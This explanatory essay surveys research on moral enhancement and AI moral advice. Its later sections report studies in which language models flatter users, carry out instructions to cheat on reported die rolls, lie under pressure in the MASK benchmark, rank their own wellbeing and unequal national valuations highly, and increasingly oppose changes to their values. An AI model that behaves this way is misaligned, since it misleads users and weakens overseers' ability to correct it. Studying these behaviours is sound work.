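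Roland Griffiths and colleagues combined psilocybin with meditation and other spiritual practices in a 2018 trial of 75 people. Six months later, those who had received high doses reported more gratitude, forgiveness and closeness to others than those who had received a very low dose. Participants' friends, relatives and colleagues also noticed improvements. This is the best evidence so far of a lasting change, and it involves several traits. But the volunteers were already interested in spiritual growth, people can usually tell whether they have had a high dose, and friends' opinions are weaker evidence than a record of what participants gave up to help others.

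Psychedelics may also strengthen whatever values people already hold. In 2021, Brian Pace and Neşe Devenot described several far-right users who kept their politics or became more extreme. The practices and people around the drug could matter as much as the drug itself. If so, psychedelic enhancement would be partly education and would depend on good teachers.

The best evidence about conduct outside the laboratory comes from a 2012 study of ADHD medication. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues followed more than 25,000 people with ADHD in Sweden and compared each person's criminal convictions on and off medication. They found that the crime rate was 32 per cent lower for men and 41 per cent lower for women while they were taking it. This is a bigger effect on serious wrongdoing than any classroom course has shown, but people may have started treatment when their lives were already improving,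 so the drugs may not account for all of the difference.

The crime rate was lower only during treatment. That is fine for patients who want help and can keep taking their pills, but it would be a serious weakness in a programme to prevent catastrophes, because anyone planning an attack could stop taking them.

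## From 2018: AI as a moral adviser

An AI moral adviser that gives reasons is a more respectful kind of influence than a pill, because advice changes nothing until someone accepts it, while a drug affects the person who takes it whether or not he agrees with its effects. Julian Savulescu, who with Persson had wanted moral bioenhancement to be compulsory, helped to design such an adviser in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017). The software would work out what a person's own principles require. They thought that even opponents of moral drugs might accept it, since it leaves the user's biology alone and she can ignore its recommendations.

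That freedom limits what an adviser can do. It could help the party guest who believes that coffee has made him fit to drive, but it could do little for the one who knows he is unfit and doesn't care. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their adviser would make people more moral only if they already had some commitment to being moral.

### One dilemma, two designs

Suppose a woman agrees to sell her laptop to her uncle for 200 dollars, then finds that a stranger online would pay 300. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses this dilemma in experiments on AI advice. The dilemma also shows how the main designs differ.

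Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would start by asking her what she considers right in various situations and work out rules from her answers, since most people can't state a moral theory. Say she puts promises to her family above money. The adviser would then collect facts she has no time to look up, such as the fees on an online sale and what her uncle would have to pay for a similar machine. If he shared the software with her, it could take his wishes into account too. It would then rank her options by how well they fit her rules. Selling to her uncle would probably come first, asking him to release her from the deal second, and selling to the stranger last. She would decide whether to follow the advice.

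For a strict utilitarian, the same software might recommend taking the 300 dollars and giving the extra hundred to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu model the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. But the adviser has no moral view of its own beyond some basic filters, which a group of experts would choose. These might stop it from ever recommending killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that doing so is occasionally right, and that people should not rely on the adviser in such cases.

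They also expect users to learn from advice that surprises them. A utilitarian whose adviser tells him to give away half his income might settle on a third, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other "reflective equilibrium".

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, thought this left the user too passive. The woman with the laptop doesn't need to understand how the adviser got from her values to its recommendation. If the machine stopped working, her decisions might be hardly better than before she had it. She is also unlikely to question her values when a reliable machine keeps drawing conclusions from them. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise the ones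 they hold, so any fixed list describes those values poorly.

The assistant Lara and Deckers themselves propose would let the user speak first and last. Suppose she says she will sell to the stranger because her uncle will understand. The assistant would have six functions, shown here with invented replies.

| Function | What the assistant might reply |
|---|---|
| Check the facts | Has your uncle said he wouldn't mind? Has he already sold his old computer? |
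| Clarify concepts | Did you make him a promise, or only discuss a price? |
| Check the logic | Would it be fair if he backed out after finding a cheaper laptop? |
| Test ethical plausibility | Here is how several ethical theories, and most people, regard broken agreements. |
| Point out personal limitations | You have slept for four hours, and tired people often deliberate badly. |
| Help to carry out the decision | How and when will you tell him? |

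The assistant would never say which buyer to choose. Lara later expanded the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* into a design for a conversational bot called SocrAI. When Nautilus published an interview about such systems, some companies had contacted Lara, but nobody had developed SocrAI commercially.

Withholding a verdict doesn't make an assistant neutral. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that the check on ethical plausibility brings in substantive moral content, even if the assistant presents it as mere information. The assistant's choice of questions also influences the woman's decision. Asking how the uncle will feel leads her towards one answer, while asking what she could do with another hundred dollars leads her towards the other. She may find leading questions harder to notice and resist than a plain recommendation.

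Both designs also assume that she stops to ask. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, which the research organisation Forethought helped to produce and published in 2026, addresses this problem with tools that work at the moment of decision. One tool, "reflection scaffolding", is a Socratic coach for tricky situations. Another, the "guardian angel", runs in the background and warns people when they are about to do something they might regret. It could interrupt the woman just before she accepts the stranger's offer.

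A guardian angel might suit the fourth guest, who had planned to take a taxi but lacked the restraint to wait for it. Regret is a limited standard, though, because a callous person regrets very little. The tool would also have to watch much of its user's life, and its maker would gain considerable influence over her. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) warn that a company could design an adviser to favour the company's interests. They suggest certifying advisers and requiring a detailed justification for every recommendation.

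### Judgement, conduct and durability

An AI adviser contributes to moral maturation only if it improves the user's judgement and conduct, and those improvements last after she stops using it.

Testing moral judgement requires a standard, and although people disagree about morality, some requirements are fairly uncontroversial. A person with good judgement gives the same answer to a question however it is worded, notices who will be affected, and gives more weight to good reasons than to bad ones. Conduct is easier to observe than judgement but more expensive to study, so researchers often instead ask people what they intend to do.

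Whether gains last matters because a tool can produce good results without improving the person who uses it. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which multiplies correctly without making its user better at arithmetic. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a similar point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that using AI to act as if one were more intelligent is easier than becoming more intelligent.

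Most people would happily keep the calculator and forget long multiplication, but someone who takes moral advice from an AI still has to judge whether the advice is any good. If she has lost that ability, she won't notice when the adviser makes a mistake or when its owner changes what it recommends. Ordinary classroom discussion remains the benchmark for any gain in judgement.

The chatbots people consult follow neither philosophical design. They usually give a verdict without first learning the user's principles, and they don't insist that she answer first. In 2026, *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* described an adviser, built from several language models, that draws on Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal. The user experiments below tested ordinary chatbots, specially instructed models or short AI-written advice, so they are only indirect evidence about what a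 purpose-built adviser could do.

### Does advice improve judgement?

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. As they report in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they then showed these answers to people who had to judge a trolley dilemma. In one version, a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

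The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans and gave each of them one of six answers, three for the sacrifice and three against. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. People tended to follow the advice in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma the advice determined which view the majority held. Knowing that a chatbot had written the advice made almost no difference.

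Participants also underestimated this influence. Eighty per cent said they would have reached the same judgement without advice. But the judgements they thought they would have made unaided differed between those who had read different answers, almost as much as their actual judgements did. If participants had been right, these imagined judgements should have been similar whichever answer they had read.

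By the standard of consistency, ChatGPT made these users' judgement worse, because their answers came to depend on which reply they received. This result calls for caution because the analysis covered only the 767 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, and people who had paid less attention may also have been less influenced. Participants also followed the supposed moral adviser about as much as they followed ChatGPT, so the experiment may mainly show how readily people take advice on unfamiliar problems. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the work in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again had much the same influence as an expert's, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift.

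Landes and colleagues studied more familiar problems, including the laptop. In their first study, 189 British participants judged six everyday dilemmas after reading four sentences of either altruistic or selfish advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate made no clear difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

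A larger study of 490 people tested whether users take an adviser's record into account. Participants answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot for help with other problems. The researchers had secretly instructed some versions to be useful and others to be useless. A useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants then saw the chatbot's advice on the original dilemma and answered it again.

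Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and the useless chatbot was as persuasive as the useful one. Some of that movement is probably noise, since few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice. But the answers also shifted in the direction of the advice. Selfish advice changed them by 22 points, compared with 15 for altruistic advice.

In a final study, the chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no more than the recommendation alone, while absurd reasons may have persuaded them less. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. Alternatively, people may already know the reasons for keeping a promise to an uncle, so hearing them again adds little. Either way, the advice did not pass the test of making users more responsive to good reasons.

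Users might do well to defer to AI if its advice were excellent, and many people think it is. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, as Scientific American reported when the study was still a preprint. Nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

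Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had found something similar when 299 American adults compared GPT-4's moral evaluations with those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed that result to GPT-4's writing style. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to try to remove the difference in style. Its participants had experience of making ethical decisions, and its results also supported the view that language models can give high-quality ethical advice.

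The raters may be right that the advice is good, but their approval doesn't show that reading it improved anyone's judgement. A model can also sound more perceptive about people than it is. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models, the newer of them GPT-4o, predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with 940 people's ratings, but clearly differed from them for 52 of the 60 situations. An adviser that makes such errors might misjudge how badly the uncle would take the news.

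### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Someone who asks for advice after a quarrel usually tells only their own side. A good friend might ask about the other side, but language models often just agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

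Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models several thousand requests for advice, and found that the models affirmed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. Two thousand of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases in which readers had decided against the poster, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

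Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set either to flatter them or not.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, with flattery | Willingness to repair the relationship, with flattery |
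|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

All the figures compare people who received flattering replies with those who received unflattering ones. Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these results.

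Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. That is awkward for Giubilini and Savulescu's design, because impartiality is one of its main attractions. If a company trained such an adviser to please users, the adviser's reputation for fairness would make its flattery more convincing.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same research suggests how this happens. In the live chats, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. It may therefore have narrowed users' concern as well as distorting their judgement. Yet participants rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

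The experiments measured participants' intentions and did not record whether they later apologised. In the live study, it is also unknown who was to blame, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. Every participant received either a flattering or a candid reply, so the experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from candour making them more willing. If some of it came from candour, the experiments are modest evidence that an honest adviser can help.

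### Cheating through a machine

Language models increasingly carry out tasks as well as give advice, so a person can now ask a machine to do something she would be ashamed to do herself. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with private die rolls, much as Kappes and colleagues did in their drug trial. Participants earned a cent for each point reported over ten rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The researchers ran the experiment with 597 people, then repeated it with 801 who could choose whether to delegate.

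| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People were less honest when they could give the machine vaguer instructions. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to vague instructions making people feel less guilty about cheating. Someone who types "if I roll a two, report a six" knows that she is lying, but she can turn a dial towards profit without thinking about what the machine will do.

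The lowest figure may exaggerate people's dishonesty, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Someone who set the dial to the middle may not have meant to lie. But this doesn't explain why honesty also fell to 75 per cent among people who had to specify every false report.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for machines. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they earned more by obeying, while four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly complied. Explicitly forbidding this particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance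 but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often.

Dishonest people have always depended partly on others' willingness to help, and a refusal gives them a chance to reconsider. An obedient machine removes that restraint. But delegation is not always harmful. In a collective risk dilemma, group members must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people became more cooperative when artificial agents played for them, perhaps because they had to commit to a strategy in advance. People were also tempted to delegate selfish choices before AI. In an older experiment cited in the same paper, people who could choose a human agent picked those who would give least to others.

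### Does disuse weaken moral skill?

These experiments measured people's judgements, intentions or choices during or soon after a single session, so they provide little evidence about what happens to someone who consults an adviser for years. In 2015, the American philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that people acquire moral skills through practice, as they do other skills, and could lose them if machines took away the chances to practise. She called this moral deskilling. For example, someone who never has to work out how to treat a difficult relative may become less able to do it.

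Lara and Deckers use Vallor's argument against systems that make moral decisions for people. They also cite Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who draw on Aristotle to argue that exercising moral understanding is part of a good life. On that view, people would lose something by handing their moral decisions to a machine, even if it always chose correctly.

The best evidence of deskilling comes from other fields. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use AI to detect growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may explain some of the fall, but a fall is what we would expect if Vallor is right.

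One reply is that people don't need to practise everything. Giubilini and Savulescu begin their paper with a person who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or which bin to use. Looking up the answer exercises no important moral skill, and software that does it for her may leave her more attention for harder questions. This seems right about cups but is less convincing about quarrels with friends, where working out what the other person feels is most of the skill.

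Another reply is that a tool can provide practice instead of replacing it, and Vallor herself thought technology might also improve moral skills. Whether the tool gives a verdict or asks a question should then matter a great deal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested a similar contrast in mathematics with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised with a chatbot that answered whatever they asked, and others with one that gave hints and avoided revealing the solution. The first raised marks on the practice problems by 48 per cent and the second by 127 per cent.

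The researchers then took the chatbots away and set an exam. Pupils whose chatbot had given answers scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils whose chatbot had given hints did about as well as those without AI. Although the study tested mathematics rather than moral reasoning, the result supports Lara and Deckers's criticism of advisers that supply verdicts. It also suggests that Socratic questioning might avoid the harm but add little to ordinary practice.

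A fair trial in moral education would compare Socratic questioning, direct advice and classroom discussion, then test students some months later without the tools. The test should include a choice that requires them to give something up, such as reporting private die rolls honestly. Lasting effects are possible in principle, although keeping a corrected belief is easier than handling a later quarrel better. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later.

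### Agreement and narrowing

An adviser can serve a group or an individual. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on thousands of people in Britain. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought legitimate rules emerge when people discuss them freely as equals.

Each member of a small group first wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system selected the statement with the best overall ranking. Members then criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

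Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, so a skilled professional might have done better. Groups can also agree on a mistake, so greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Still, the procedure makes people state their own view first and then read a text that takes account of other people's objections, which the flattering models in Cheng's experiments rarely encouraged.

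If a whole population consults the same few models, however, people may come to agree without much thought. Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues called this danger the lock-in hypothesis in a 2025 paper. Models learn beliefs from what people write, repeat them to users, and later learn from text written under the models' influence. People may then mistake their own opinions, repeated by a model, for independent confirmation.

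Suppose a hundred people each estimate some quantity, with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of

10 ÷ √100 = 1 point

A model learns this average and everyone adopts it. Each later model learns from what people say after adopting the previous model's answer. If the models treat the hundred estimates in each round as new evidence, then after 25 rounds the calculated error will be 10 ÷ √2,500, or 0.2 points. Nobody has made a new observation, so the real error is still about 1 point, but the group has become five times as confident and has less reason to listen to anyone who disagrees.

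Qiu and colleagues studied this kind of loop mathematically and in simulations with language models, where it could lead a group to settle firmly on a false belief. They also analysed a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models and found that, after new versions appeared, there were sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas people discussed. These drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the data cannot show that people's views had narrowed.

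Narrowing is not always bad either, since near-universal agreement that slavery is wrong is also a loss of diversity. But narrowing could turn into value lock-in if people stop being able to notice and correct their mistakes. Users can resist this to some extent by asking for the best case against their own view, much as Krügel and colleagues recommend asking a chatbot for alternative arguments. Developers could also train models to offer such arguments unprompted.

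But developers have a commercial reason to do the opposite. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies train models partly on what users like, and users like agreement. Users of a flattering model would hear that their existing opinions are correct, so the model could preserve disagreements that Qiu's loop would tend to erase. The woman who wants to break her agreement and the uncle who thinks she is cheating him could both consult the same chatbot and come away feeling they were right.

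## From 2020: whether machines grow more ethical as they grow more capable

A chatbot that tells both the woman and her uncle that they are right is probably not flattering them out of ignorance, since it has learned from more moral philosophy than either could read in a lifetime. Like the guests leaving the party, a machine can be mature in some respects and immature in others. Researchers have therefore begun to test a model's moral knowledge, values and behavior separately. In this research, a model values an outcome if it consistently chooses that outcome over others, whether or not it has any feelings about it.

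Since 2020, more capable models have generally known more about morality. Their values and conduct seem to depend more on how developers train them than on how capable they are, and on some tests the more capable models have behaved worse.

### Three accounts of capability and ethics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that capability and ethics need not go together. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips needs this skill as much as a doctor does, and improving the skill gives the agent no reason to change its goal.

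A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and want to do it. Bostrom allowed that full rationality might include this, but argued that a machine could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational in that sense, and would be just as dangerous. He also predicted that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as surviving, acquiring resources and protecting their present goals from change, because these help achieve almost any final goal. But the thesis only concerns what is possible, not how often the methods developers use will produce capable machines with bad goals.

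Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a reason to expect some connection. They treat a moral decision as a computation that a finite agent can only approximate. The agent's moral breadth, *b*, is the number of parties it tells apart plus the number of relationships between them that it takes into account. Its moral depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. Both use up a limited budget, *B*, of time, memory and computing power. In their simplest model,

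α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*

where α is the cost of representing each item, β is the cost of looking ahead, and *p* determines how quickly that cost rises with distance. If all three equal 1 and the budget is 100, an agent that keeps track of 10 items can look nine steps ahead, but one that keeps track of 50 can look only one step ahead.

In the worked example, a moderator oversees a tiny online network of two extremists, two moderates and a well-connected user who links them. Punishing someone immediately makes the network less polarised but causes resentment, which spreads. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, it seems best to punish the connector along with the extremists. Over ten steps, it is better to punish only the extremists, because the connector's resentment eventually reaches everyone. If the moderator's model groups the connector with the extremists, the moderator cannot choose the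 better option however far ahead it looks.

Kanwal and colleagues measure such a mistake by its moral regret, which is the difference between the best result an unlimited agent could have achieved and the result the actual agent achieved. They define moral progress as lower average regret on the same budget. By that definition, a machine doesn't make moral progress just because its budget grows. However, they also describe a second kind of progress, in which technology or institutions expand what agents can consider.

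Kanwal and colleagues use the same idea to explain why ethical theories differ. Utilitarians put most of their effort into considering many people, since everyone's welfare counts. Contractualists, who ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects, consider fewer people in more depth. Rule-followers save effort by ruling out many options in advance. Kanwal and colleagues admit that these are caricatures, but the idea is useful for understanding disagreement. Two people with the same values may reach different conclusions because one has thought about more people and the other further ahead.

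The framework starts from a correct moral objective and assumes that the agent pursues it, so it doesn't imply that capable machines will be good. More breadth and depth would help the guest who sincerely believes that coffee has made him fit to drive, but they would also help Bostrom's machine make more paperclips, so the two accounts are compatible.

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Thomas Doctor and colleagues (2022) tie intelligence to ethics much more closely. They measure an agent's intelligence by the range of what it cares about. Care means concern with relieving stress, and stress is roughly the gap between how things are and how they should be for some being. A bacterium's concerns extend over a tiny distance and a short time, a dog's extend further, and a person can work for strangers who will live after his death. Their ideal is the Buddhist vow to seek awakening for the sake of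 all sentient life, which they suggest as a design principle for AI. An agent that takes on so large a goal would have to keep becoming more intelligent to pursue it.

But an agent's goals can cover millions of people without being good for them. A general who plans to conquer a continent has wide concerns in this sense, and so does the paperclip machine. Counting only the size of an agent's goals is therefore a poor way to measure ethics. If the measure counts only concern for others, an agent can be very intelligent and still care little about them, as Bostrom claimed. Doctor and colleagues describe one part of moral maturation well, the range of concern, but give little reason to expect that it will grow by itself.

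### What models know

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a moral benchmark (a standard set of test questions). *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lists its topics as justice, duties, virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. A typical common-sense question describes something a person did and asks whether it was clearly wrong.

Larger models did better on ETHICS, which could mean that they were becoming more ethical or just better at tests. To check, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, ranging from school mathematics to medical exams. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71 per cent of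 the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When no two models tie, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

for *n* models. Imagine that five models come first to fifth in capability, and that their order on a safety test is the same except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models have moved by one place, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24), or 80 per cent. Identical rankings would give 100 per cent and exactly opposite rankings −100 per cent. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number meant safer behaviour.

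| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday cases | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
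| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. ETHICS scores correlated with general capability about as strongly as students' maths scores on the two main American college entrance exams correlate with each other (about 82 per cent). A company could train a larger model, report a higher ETHICS score and call it progress in safety without having worked on ethics. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

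The last two rows show the opposite trend, with more capable chat models flattering users more and behaving worse in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour often don't. They warn that this is only a rough guide and that researchers need to check each new test.

Later work confirms that language models acquire moral knowledge fairly easily. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) studied base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Its method searches for a set of answers that fit together, without using any answers from people. On the common-sense part of ETHICS, this raised one small model's accuracy from 65 to 86 per cent and another's from 67 to 96 per cent. The method apparently drew out knowledge the models already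 had.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with participants in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Larger models matched human preferences more closely, in a regular pattern that also held within model families. But participants tended to spare people of higher social status, so a closer match is not always a moral improvement.

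Results on harder tests are similar. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models can identify the morally relevant facts of a case and weigh them at least as well as human experts. It replies to several sceptical studies, some of which found that models' moral judgements agree only weakly with people's. Both findings could be true, since experts often disagree with the public too.

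### Machines at Stage 6

Researchers have also given models the tests that psychologists developed for people. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) used Rest's questionnaire. GPT-3, from 2020, did no better than chance, while GPT-4, from 2023, scored about as high as a typical graduate student. Kohlberg's boys took twenty-six years to rise less than two stages, so the models' three-year gain looked like very fast moral development.

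In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is development. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and his drug, and had other language models grade each answer by Kohlberg's stages. The graders placed 86 per cent of the answers at Stages 5 and 6, which the researchers estimate only about a fifth of people reach. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), averaged above Stage 5. Larger models scored a little higher, but size explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Each model also reasoned at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, whereas people's reasoning varies between dilemmas.

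Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. They suspect that models trained on people's ratings learn to talk about rights and universal principles because raters approve of such talk. Several models gave reasons from a higher stage than their chosen actions seemed to reflect. The gap was widest in mid-sized models and narrowest in the largest ones trained to reason at length.

Some of these inferences are weak. Models learn from adult writing all at once, so a machine would not obviously have to pass through Stage 4 to reach genuine moral understanding. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than choices, so it is also unclear how an action can belong to a lower stage than its justification. And the Heinz dilemma is in many textbooks, so models have almost certainly seen good answers to it. The results do show that a stage test can no longer distinguish a mature model from one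 that has learned how mature people write, because even the smallest models score near the top.

### What models value

To find out what models value, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², so that the chance of a model choosing *x* over *y* was

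Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. This formula cannot closely fit the choices of a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The more capable models fitted it better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle like this. As models became more capable, their values also became more alike, perhaps because the models learn from much the same text.

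A model's values can be coherent without being good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring. But they were also more opposed to having their values changed in future, as Bostrom had predicted for agents in general, and a model that prefers to keep its values will also prefer to keep the mistaken ones. Mazeika and colleagues stress that the results don't show models actively resisting change.

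Several studies from 2026 suggest that these values are less consistent than they appear. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied outcomes step by step and checked whether models' preferences moved consistently in one direction. For example, someone who minds a small injury should mind a serious one more. Models often failed this test and were substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries changed with the context in which people deployed it. Models may have different values in different contexts, or they may have no preferences stable enough to count as values.

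Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model will work harder for what it prefers. They ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, as part of a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund something that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which prize was on offer.

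| What the researchers compared | Share of contests won by the first version |
|---|---|
| A prize the model preferred, against one it did not | 51% |
| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 77% |
| A harmful prize, against no prize | 41% |

The preferred prizes made no detectable difference, although the second row shows the models could write better when told to. The third row is more encouraging, because models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, but nobody had deliberately trained them to prefer one nationality to another. So the values that affected behaviour may have been the ones developers instilled deliberately.

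Zhou and Ackerman did not test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and an effect could still appear in those. Preferences could also affect behavior in ways other than making essays slightly better. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study in which models' preferences did affect their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

### What models do

Honesty is a good test of conduct because researchers can separate it from knowledge. A model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model says when nothing is at stake.

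Each of their 1,500 cases concerns a fact that anyone could check. They ask the model about it neutrally several times to establish what it believes. They also put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing a statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. They count a lie if the two answers differ, but not if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief.

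They tested 30 models, and none of the leading models they highlight was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87 per cent with accuracy and −60 per cent with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more of the facts but lie about them more often.

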